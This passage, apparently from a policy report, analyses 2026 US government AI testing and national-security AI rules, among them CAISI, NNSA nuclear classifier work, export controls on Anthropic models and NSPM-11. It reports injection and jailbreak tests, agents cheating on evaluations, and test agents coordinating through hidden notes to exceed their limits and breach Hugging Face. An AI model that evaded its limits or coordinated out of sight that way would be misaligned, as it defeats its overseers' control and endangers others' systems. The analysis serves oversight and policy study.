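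An earlier report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025), came closer to addressing safety. To test how easily outsiders could turn DeepSeek's models against their users, CAISI put AI agents in a simulated workplace and hid malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow those instructions. With a common jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards), the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. These tests measure resistance to attackers, so an agent could pass them all and still deceive its operator when no attacker is involved.

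### Results on American models, and tests for deception

CAISI's recent reports include American models mainly for comparison with Chinese ones. They give the share of cyber challenges that GPT-5.5 solved, 71 percent, but not what CAISI found when it tested the safeguards of an unreleased American model.

In June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the AP wrote that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. The AP's claim is slightly overstated, since NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, and an item on its successor GLM-5.3, released on August 14. The instruction therefore seems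 to have stopped reports on American models, or at least not to have stopped all reports on Chinese ones.

Some secrecy may be justified, because a detailed account of how a model finds software flaws could help attackers, and companies may be more candid with a tester that keeps its findings confidential. But CAISI could publish a model's overall score, or say whether the company fixed a problem, without helping attackers much. If it publishes neither, customers have to rely on the company's account of what the government found.

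CAISI's mandate does not list deception or autonomous misbehavior among the risks of American models. Like the AI Action Plan, it mentions malicious behavior only in adversaries' systems. This distinction is odd, since a model built in any country can learn to deceive without its developers intending it. The mandate's reference to "demonstrable" risks also favors those that testers already know how to measure.

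CAISI's research blog has discussed AI agents that cheat on evaluations, which it treats as a problem partly because cheating makes scores unreliable. In the fall of 2026, CAISI also published practices for responding to incidents during AI training and evaluation. That summer, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each broken into other organizations' systems during tests.

On November 24 CAISI asked for comments on its newest draft guidance, which returns to misuse and was announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the difference a model makes to what a person can do. In a typical uplift study, one group of novices attempts a task with the model, another attempts it with only a search engine, and the researchers compare the results. This is better evidence than quizzing the model, because a model may answer questions about a virus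 correctly without helping a beginner handle it. But an uplift study measures what people can do, so it would not detect an agent that acts against its user. Comments are open until February 22, 2027.

### Nuclear tests at NNSA

AI companies cannot test models for nuclear weapons knowledge alone, because their staff generally cannot lawfully see the classified information needed to judge an answer about weapon design. Testers without that information may be alarmed by a wrong answer that sounds impressive, or may fail to notice a correct one.

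NNSA has tested Anthropic's models since April 2024. In a secure government environment, its specialists try to get a model to give information that would help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. They can then tell Anthropic where the model gives away too much, in terms its staff are allowed to hear. Anthropic decides how to respond. The questions, answers and scores stay classified, so the public cannot learn how well any particular model did.

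The best-documented product of this work is a classifier that Anthropic described in August 2025. The program sorts conversations into dangerous and harmless ones. It should flag a request for help with a bomb design but not a student's question about how a reactor works. Because NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, NNSA drew up a list of warning signs that it could give to Anthropic's staff. Anthropic used the list to write more than 300 artificial test questions and to build the classifier.

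Anthropic reported that the classifier was 96 percent accurate in preliminary tests, catching about 95 percent of the questions about weapons and flagging none of the harmless ones. These results are good, but the sample was small and artificial. In actual use, nearly all conversations about nuclear matters are harmless, so a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand could raise more false alarms than true ones. Such a classifier would probably still get through a few hundred test questions without a false alarm. Anthropic did find some false alarms after deployment, when events in the Middle East had led more people to ask about nuclear weapons. It dealt with them by having another model review the flagged conversations in context.

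The method suits secrets of this kind. Anthropic offered to share its approach with other developers through an industry group, but adoption is voluntary. The classifier monitors Anthropic's own service, so it does not cover models whose weights anyone can download.

### What the June 2 order set up

Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* in private on June 2, 2026. He had planned to sign a draft on May 21 and had invited AI executives, but he called off the signing hours beforehand. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, says he reportedly called it off after David Sacks, who was no longer his AI adviser, raised concerns.

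Accounts of the dropped draft conflict. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes 90 days of mandatory testing, while Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the draft "nearly identical" to the order that Trump signed. Both could be right about most of the text if the main change was to the testing window, but Lennett is unlikely to have overlooked a difference as large as compulsory testing. It is safer to conclude that the window shrank.

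*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gives the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a four-step testing scheme.

1. The agencies develop a classified process for measuring a model's cyber capabilities, and a threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered. The NSA director decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency and others from the Pentagon.
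3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can find and repair weaknesses in important systems such as power grids and banks.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which can be some time before the public does. If the developer releases the model in stages, the government may therefore have more than 30 days to react before the public gets it.

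CAISI has a small part in the scheme. Trump told the agencies to consult NIST when they design it, but he left the Commerce Department off the list of officials whom the NSA director must consult about a particular model. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the scheme the administration's first direct engagement with pre-deployment tests of frontier models. That is true of this president's orders, but CAISI and its predecessor had run such tests under agreements since 2024.

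NSA is in some ways a natural choice. Its staff break into foreign computer systems, so they know which of a model's techniques would work against a well-defended target. But NSA also wants such tools for itself, so when it learns of a new way to break into computers, it has a reason to keep the method secret as well as a reason to have the flaw fixed. The order offsets this a little by creating a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find software flaws and distribute fixes.

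Under the final clause of the testing section, nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Lawyers would read this narrowly: officials can't cite this section as authority for a license, but they keep the powers they have under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those other powers.

### The export control on Anthropic's models

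On June 12 Lutnick wrote to Anthropic about two of its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, the letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to the models, anywhere in the world. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

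The trouble had started when, according to press reports, an American company told senior officials that researchers could jailbreak the models and reach their full hacking abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the concern. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, would neither confirm nor deny this to a House committee. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI.

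If Kessler's account is right, CAISI has more power behind it than is usually assumed. It cannot stop a model itself, but it belongs to a department that can, at least for foreign users. Kessler also said that no other department had to approve the letter and that none had reviewed it. For an ordinary export license, the State, Defense and Energy departments would have had a say.

The directive's legal basis was shaky. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on new technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown noted that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology, and that it had told industry in three published opinions that using software remotely was not an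 export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought it had none. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

The restriction lasted two and a half weeks. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved American organizations, including ones that run critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he cited "significant progress" in talks and a promise by Anthropic to work with the government on standards and releases. On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models.

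By then Anthropic had added new safeguards. It said CAISI had tested them and found them "extraordinarily strong", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. CAISI's own report would be better evidence than Anthropic's quotation from it. Anthropic also promised to give government partners early access to models that advance security-sensitive capabilities and to tell them quickly about new jailbreaks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

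This action had all four parts of a safety provision: an official with a duty to act, a particular model, a trigger and a consequence, but nobody had written them down beforehand. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected that this action did not follow a process that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". Other developers still do not know how serious a jailbreak has to be before they receive such a letter.

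Export controls are more limited than this episode may suggest. This one worked as a ban because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American. A company that checked its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans. An export control would also do little about a model that is dangerous inside the company that built it, if only Americans use it there.

### The framework that followed

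The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework on time and would not publish it. Unlike the benchmark and the threshold, the framework is not classified, and outsiders had expected to read it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended a White House meeting the next day. By their account, reported in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several agencies review the models, and they asked companies for versions as close to release as possible. During the review, the model stays in a high-security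 environment that logs everyone who uses it, and employees have only limited access.

Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took that last condition to mean that a company would have to restrict its own staff's use of the model while the government examined it. Such a restriction would partly address Oscar Delaney's concern about the models that companies use internally before release. But if the company hands over only a nearly finished model, most of its internal use will already have happened.

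Excluding open models is harder to defend as a safety measure. Nobody can recall published weights, so testing an open model can prevent harm only if it happens before release. An administration that wants American open models to compete with Chinese ones has an economic reason to exempt them from review. Some open-model developers also dislike the exclusion, because customers may prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

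The companies at the August 4 meeting, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the scheme. Neither the government nor the companies appear to have published a list of the models submitted since then. The clearest example of a staged release predates the framework. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI had shown the government what the model could do and limited the release at the government's request, which it called a short-term step.

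Attempts to get the text have mostly failed. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages in September that revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The White House later refused to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the group, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

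### The dispute over voluntary testing

Supporters of voluntary testing argue that officials need the developers' engineers to set up a model properly and explain odd results, and that engineers help more willingly when their company has not been ordered to take part. They also say a law would take Congress years and might set a threshold that is out of date within months. The Congressional Research Service accepts that the review could reveal weaknesses and ways to abuse a model earlier than before. BGR calls the framework "a workable starting point". Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

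A developer can decline to take part, which the Congressional Research Service lists among the possible gaps, along with a threshold that is too narrow and a review that is too short. Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, praised Anthropic for cooperating and then asked whether the government could compel the next company. Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

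His answer makes the scheme less voluntary than its name suggests, and it has drawn criticism from people who otherwise disagree. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill to put oversight of frontier models under civilian control, objected that the work belonged in a civilian agency that people can see and question. Both have a point, because while a private threat may well persuade a reluctant company to take part, the company cannot then easily show that officials treated it like its rivals, and the public cannot tell whether officials let something dangerous through.

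Another complaint is about what the tests measure. Researchers at IAPS called the order's focus on cyber capabilities understandable but questioned whether it would be enough for future models. The breaches of summer 2026 illustrate the problem. OpenAI's researchers said that agents testing an unreleased model had struggled with their security tasks under normal constraints and had begun leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The agents eventually shared partial exploits and assigned work, and the episode ended with a breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A cyber benchmark would have recorded how many tasks such agents could solve, but not necessarily that they had organized themselves to get around their limits, which many people found more worrying.

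Tests of cyber capability and tests of behavior can support each other. An agent that misbehaves is more dangerous if it is also good at breaking into computers, so a high cyber score is a reason to examine a model's behavior more closely. The published order does not direct the NSA to do this, and the unpublished framework may or may not.

Jake Taylor, who helped set up the original center at NIST, criticizes the secrecy and wants public, standardized tests with results that outsiders can interpret. His *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) contrasts the breaches with an AI system's new mathematical results, which came with proofs that other people could check. The comparison is limited because nobody knows how to write a proof that a model will behave well. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly warns against relying on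 "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Secret benchmarks do have an advantage, shown by CAISI's private tests of DeepSeek V4, in that developers cannot train a model to pass them. The government could keep the questions secret and still publish the scores.

### Models the government trains or adapts

None of the three channels clearly covers the government's own models. CAISI's mandate covers commercial systems, the June 2 order is written for private developers, and the framework's reported exclusion of open models would leave out Genesis-Science-1. A national laboratory could ask CAISI or the NSA to test a model, but no published document requires it to.

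CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, to help evaluate AI for USAi, a service that offers models to federal agencies. These evaluations apply when an agency acquires a model, so they would not catch changes the agency makes afterward, such as further training on its own documents.

The gap matters most for the frontier models that DOE and NNSA have tuned for the Genesis Mission. Anthropic's classifier might not be running inside a classified network, and many legitimate users there have to ask about weapon design anyway. NNSA's specialists are best able to test a model tuned for such work, but they would not be independent. The president could have ordered a second evaluation from the NSA or CAISI without the legal difficulties that arise with companies.

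## What do the 2026 rules for military and intelligence AI require?

Three days after the June 2 order on testing private developers' models, President Trump signed a memorandum on national security agencies' own use of AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs these agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly, test them, keep them controllable and ensure that vendors cannot switch them off. It covers all the AI they adopt, including models they customize, which the other testing channels largely miss. But it sets no score or standard that a system must meet before use. It leaves most of the detail to later documents, due by September 3 and October 3, 2026. One of these, a new directive on autonomous weapons, was not public by early December.

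### The four pillars

The policy has four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under adoption, agencies must find missions where AI would help, remove "unnecessary barriers" and make frontier models widely available to their staff "without delay". The memorandum doesn't identify the unnecessary barriers, so an official could count a two-month safety test as one. Agencies also had until October 3 to revise their purchasing rules so that they can bring in new models from several vendors. Using several vendors has a safety benefit, because an agency can withdraw a faulty model more easily if another can replace it, but it also gives testers more models to evaluate.

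Adaptation means fitting commercial or open-source AI to its intended use. Where security or mission needs rule out a commercial product, agencies may customize a model or develop their own, and they should share the results where possible. Sharing saves work, but it can also spread an undetected fault from one agency to another, which may use the model for a job nobody has tested it on.

The main safety provision is in the assurance pillar. Agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines all four qualities:

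| Quality | Definition, in brief | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | A translation model drops the word "not" from a clear recording |
| Robustness | It maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended operating conditions | A drone trained on desert images cannot recognize vehicles in snow |
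| Steerability | People can shape its internal behavior to pursue given objectives | A planning agent told to save fuel keeps favoring speed |
| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and outcomes and take corrective action | An agent goes on changing a network after its operators tell it to stop |

The definitions are useful because the faults need different tests. For example, a reliable and steerable agent would pass a test of accuracy but still lack controllability if it worked too fast for anyone to review its actions in time to correct them.

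The requirement is weaker than the definitions, because a vendor can design a system to be controllable and still fail to make it so. Agencies must also carry out "rigorous" testing, evaluation, validation and verification to assure confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability. Of the four qualities in the table, only reliability is on that list. A careful agency would test the other three anyway, and the standard test methods that Trump ordered may cover them.

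The last pillar, accountability, forbids agencies from using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance. It makes commanders and agency heads responsible for complying. It does not make them similarly responsible for deploying a system they cannot correct, although military law and ordinary chains of command may.

### Operators' control and vendors' control

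The definition of controllability covers operators' ability to correct an AI system, and a separate clause in the assurance pillar covers vendors' ability to change it or shut it off. Under that clause, agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary is able to disable, degrade or prevent the use of a system that personnel depend on for their missions, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

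The memorandum's grammar leaves unclear whether a vendor could disable a system with government approval. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum applies the approval exception to disabling, degrading and modifying alike. On that reading, the headline of Constantin (2026), *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*, slightly overstates the restriction with its reference to vendors being banned from "pulling the plug", because they could still do so with approval.

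The clause sets a demanding standard because it concerns what a vendor is able to do. A contract can forbid a company to shut down a model, but the company could still do so if the model runs on its own servers. Meeting the standard literally would often require the government to hold a copy of the model and run it on machines the vendor cannot access.

This would prevent a vendor that objects to a war from withdrawing a model that a unit relies on to sort drone video. It would also protect the unit from an intruder who breaks into the vendor's network and sends out a corrupted update. It would help testers too, because results for one version of a model may not hold for the next. But it would not protect against a fault that was in the model from the start, which operators would need to notice and be able to correct.

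The two kinds of control could conflict if a developer finds a dangerous fault after delivery. Suppose a company learns that its model sometimes hides its own errors from users. The company could repair or withdraw the public version within hours. It would need approval to do the same with the government's copy, but the memorandum does not name an official to give approval, set a time limit for an answer or make an exception for emergencies. The memorandum also does not require the company to report the fault, so the agency's operators, who are supposed to take corrective action, may not know about it.

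The government still has good reason to want the final decision. Withdrawing a model in the middle of an operation could lead to deaths, and a hasty repair can add new faults. Contracts could reconcile the two aims fairly cheaply by requiring vendors to report serious faults at once, letting a duty officer approve repairs at any hour, and providing for an older version to be kept ready. Agencies could also approve certain emergency repairs in advance.

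Trump added a penalty requiring agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. The penalty extends to subcontractors. It may make vendors more hesitant to suspend a faulty model, since a company that had done so twice might worry about losing its contracts, although a company that kept supplying unreliable models would also be violating the policy. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year, for purposes such as testing or critical missions, and must report each one to the president's science and national security advisers within 30 days.

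### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The vendor clause followed a dispute over who may limit the military's use of a model. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their AI. This conflicted with Anthropic's contract, which barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic refused to drop either limit. The Pentagon rejected the company's position on February 27, which led to the supply chain designation that a court later blocked.

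Anthropic argued that frontier models were not yet reliable enough for weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. It also considered mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, and worried that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. The Pentagon held that the law and the chain of command already set the limits, and that a supplier should not add its own. A defense official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

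Anthropic's case was strongest on weapons. A developer knows a lot about how often its model fails, and a limit based on that knowledge is like the maximum load an engineer sets for a crane. Anthropic's surveillance limit rested more on a political judgment, which the Pentagon could reasonably say belongs to elected officials. That argument is weaker when the law is unclear and the executive branch interprets it for itself.

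NSPM-11 settles only part of this. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the vendor clause gives the government control of a deployed system but leaves open whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what uses are acceptable (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Council on Foreign Relations). The accountability pillar's ban on unlawful surveillance also doesn't address Anthropic's objection, which was about surveillance that officials might consider lawful.

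Developers train models to refuse some requests, and the memorandum doesn't specify whether a developer has kept a capability to "prevent use" if its model refuses to help a military planner. An agency that thinks such refusals count might have them trained out, and would then need to test the altered model again.

Horowitz also asked how the United States would benefit from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company. The administration answered in its fact sheet that the earlier policy had fostered "dangerous single-vendor dependencies". Buying from several companies reduces the harm if one leaves, but it does not justify driving one out.

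### The update to the autonomous weapons directive

The Pentagon's own limits on autonomy in weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) called the rejection of Anthropic's limits a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards, but the Pentagon could refuse a supplier's limits and still keep strict ones of its own.

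The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Liang notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. The directive also requires two reviews of most new autonomous weapons, one before formal development and one before fielding. As Breaking Defense reported, the deputy secretary may waive either or both reviews for urgent military need, and the rules do not cover early research or field experiments.

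Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and told him to review it every year. The new version must respect the chain of command and fit the four pillars, so controllability should be one of its goals. The memorandum does not require Hegseth to keep the two reviews or the wording on human judgment.

The deadline was September 3. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that the government had not published the new version by late September (谭, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, 2026), and no public version had appeared by early December. Hegseth may have missed the deadline or issued the update without publishing it. Keeping the update unpublished would be a change in practice, since the 2023 directive is public.

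The few clues to what the update might contain conflict. According to a Washington Post report relayed by Xinhua, American and Russian diplomats pushed in September to weaken a UN text on lethal autonomous weapons. They succeeded in removing requirements that such systems work predictably and reliably and that people review targets chosen by AI before a strike. Some of these requirements resemble provisions in the 2023 directive. But governments often resist international commitments to things they already do at home, so this is weak evidence about the Pentagon's own rules.

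The defense official who spoke to NOTUS said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". This goes further than the text. A person can satisfy "appropriate levels of human judgment" by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then picks its own targets. Definitions are a wider problem, and Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing ones.

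Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the update because he trusts the military to want weapons that work. Militaries do have a strong interest in reliability, but their interest in review procedures weakens when an opponent is fielding drones by the thousand. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, sent Hegseth six questions about the update. According to his office, they included how it would prevent friendly fire and whether the Pentagon had studied adversaries' efforts to turn host countries against American bases by causing accidents.

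The Pentagon is reorganizing to use far more autonomous weapons. On September 30 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that its planners aim for a first working capability by October 1, 2027. They were due to send guidance to the forces by December 4, so the services may be planning careers and units around these weapons before the public has seen the rules for them.

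In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that would put the directive's review process into law. Liang reports that the bill would also require a way for operators to intervene in or stop a system's operation, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how the system selected its targets. These requirements are much more specific than "controllable". The House committee's version asks the Pentagon to address many of the same issues in an updated directive, but gives it more discretion.

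### The other safety tasks and their deadlines

Trump assigned several other tasks that bear on safety:

| Task | Who leads | Due | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance policy for AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director | September 3 | Not specified |
| Annex on sensitive issues | Not specified | September 3 | Classified |
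| Computing roadmap, with plans for an AI test range | The president's science adviser and the budget director | September 3 | Not specified |
| Joint strategy for AI risk management, with baseline security practices | The intelligence director, the Pentagon and the NSA | October 3 | After White House review |
| Standard test methods | The Pentagon, through the NSA, and the intelligence director | October 3 | After review, "where appropriate" |
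| Research on reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability | All agencies | None | Not specified |
| National security uses of AI through the Genesis Mission | DOE | None | Not specified |

Outsiders cannot easily judge compliance from the deadlines. The roadmap due in September only had to include plans for a test range, and the range itself depends on money from Congress. The test methods due in October went to the science adviser and the national cyber director for review, so the agencies could have met that deadline without publishing anything.

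The standard test methods are probably the most valuable item. If the NSA and the Pentagon test the same model in different ways, neither can rely on the other's result, and a vendor can cite the more favorable one. Common methods would prevent both problems. The memorandum calls for them to include ways to check that high-security systems meet requirements and to maintain those systems, which matters for models that change after delivery.

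Testing the model alone will not catch every dangerous failure. NOTUS reports that early in the war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their records listed as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The report does not establish that AI chose the target. But a model that performed perfectly in a laboratory could pass on the same error, so testers would also need to examine the data it relies on and the people who work with it, which a test range could let them do.

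Agencies must "prioritize" research on the four qualities, subject to available funds, but Trump named no lead agency and set no amount. An agency could cite AI Forge, DARPA's university program on control and related subjects, as evidence of compliance. DOE must also use the Genesis Mission to develop capabilities for applying AI to national security, including through partnerships with companies. This task comes with no new test, but any AI that national security agencies adopt from the work would fall under the assurance pillar.

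The memorandum also defines "AI incident response", which covers detecting, analyzing and recovering from malfunctions and attacks, but the term appears nowhere else in the text. The public part of NSPM-11 does not require any agency to prepare such a response or report an incident. The classified annex or the governance policy may use the term.

### Which duties in NSM-25 ended

NSPM-11 replaced Biden's NSM-25 and its "associated guidance". AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* classifies NSM-25 as applying mainly to government rather than to companies, and the same is true of NSPM-11. The two memoranda differ more in what they direct the government to look for.

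NSM-25 gave the AI Safety Institute 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to cover whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious behavior autonomously, or automate the development of other models with such abilities. The institute had to report to the president at least once a year. The NSA and the NNSA had to build the capacity to test rapidly for cyber and nuclear risks, respectively.

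A separate framework governed the agencies' own uses of AI. According to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), it prohibited certain uses, identified high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. Agencies could not, for example, remove people from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. They also had to inventory their high-impact uses every year.

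| Duty under NSM-25 or its framework | Position after NSPM-11 |
|---|---|
| Voluntary tests of frontier models before release | Duty ended; CAISI, the institute's successor, still tests under its agreements with developers |
| Capacity for classified cyber tests at the NSA | Duty ended; the June 2 order gives the NSA a similar role |
| Capacity for nuclear tests at the NNSA | Duty ended; the NNSA had begun such tests before NSM-25 |
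| Prohibited uses | List ended; NSPM-11 bars censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance |
| Minimum practices for high-impact uses | Ended; the new governance policy may replace them |
| Yearly inventory of high-impact uses | Ended; the new policy must contain reporting requirements |

Nguyen describes the change as a move from voluntary testing at a civilian standards body to testing "in-house". That broadly matches the two texts, although NSM-25 had also given work to the NSA and the NNSA. The purpose of the tests also changed. The institute looked for dangers to the public in models that anyone might soon use, while NSPM-11 requires agencies to check whether a system is fit for their own missions. The second kind of test cannot replace the first, because a model that writes excellent malware on command could be fit for a cyber unit's mission and still be dangerous to the public.

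The loss of the framework may be temporary. Trump told the drafters of the new governance policy to make it consistent "to the extent appropriate" with M-25-21, the budget office's rules for AI in civilian agencies. Those rules require tests before use, impact assessments and human oversight for high-impact AI. If the drafters followed them closely, national security agencies would regain many of the lost safeguards, but the qualifier also lets the drafters leave out any requirement they find inconvenient. NSPM-11 contains no substitute for the prohibition on nuclear decisions, but the Senate committee's bill would forbid using AI to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

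### The critics and defenders of NSPM-11

Observers disagree about how much changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. Horowitz found "more continuity than change", because both presidents wanted humans to stay responsible for AI and wanted the agencies to use more of it. Horowitz is right about the broad aims, but the change was large for an official deciding whether to deploy a particular system, because the old framework listed prohibited uses and the new memorandum mostly states qualities to aim for.

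The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights while giving agencies little idea how to protect them. The public text supports this complaint. EPIC wrote four days after the signing, so it could not judge the governance policy, which was still months away. But Trump rescinded the old guidance immediately and gave his officials 90 days to write the new one, which left a gap for no obvious reason.

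EPIC also objected that the memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens", even though constitutional protections extend to noncitizens in the United States. The wording could mislead an analyst who reads it as the whole rule, but it does not change anyone's rights, because a memorandum cannot override the Constitution and this one requires agencies to follow applicable law.

Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* welcomed the memorandum on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, and highlighted the document's updated policies and plans to hire more technical staff. Nguyen defended it more fully, arguing that the government depends on AI it did not build and cannot replicate, so it has to develop the means to trust it. He calls the result "assured intelligence", which he takes to mean that a system is tested before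 deployment, monitored while it runs and "severable the moment it goes wrong".

This would be a good standard, but Trump's memorandum requires less than Nguyen describes. It requires testing, but the testing doesn't have to come before deployment. Controllability includes monitoring and "corrective action as needed", which could mean switching a system off or only adjusting it. Nguyen also expects independent evaluation, but the word "independent" does not appear in the text. The agencies that want the systems would write the test methods and could run the tests themselves.

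He proposes that Congress write the main elements into defense and intelligence law and pay for independent evaluation. Horowitz started out more skeptical but reached a similar conclusion. He thinks a system of human accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect checks and balances, and he doubts that this White House does.

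## Do any of these measures address loss of control?

These measures address loss of control only in part. NSPM-11 requires agencies to use AI designed to be controllable, and AI Forge is meant to fund research on how to build such systems. But the published measures do not require officials to take any specific action when an AI system deceives its operators or ignores a command to stop. Congress has considered stronger rules but so far has only mandated a committee to study the subject.

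### Naming the danger, researching it and acting on it

A measure can address loss of control by naming it as a danger for officials to consider, by funding or ordering research, or by requiring action when signs of it appear. For example, a laboratory might have to shut down any agent that disables its own monitoring, and explain what happened before restarting it. Naming the danger and researching it are useful preparation, but neither would stop an agent that had begun to misbehave.

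| Measure | Furthest point reached | How |
|---|---|---|
| FASST bill (2024, never enacted) | Research | Listed deception and unwanted autonomous action as risks, and ordered alignment research |
| AI Action Plan | Research | Recommends research on AI control without naming loss of control |
| Genesis Mission order | None | Protects data and access |
| Fiscal 2026 defense act, section 1535 | Research | Orders a Pentagon committee to study AGI and human override |
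| June 2 executive order | None | Covers cyber capabilities |
| NSPM-11 | Research, plus a design rule | Requires AI designed so that people can correct it |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025, not enacted) | Naming, plus compulsory tests | Would make developers submit models for testing |

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

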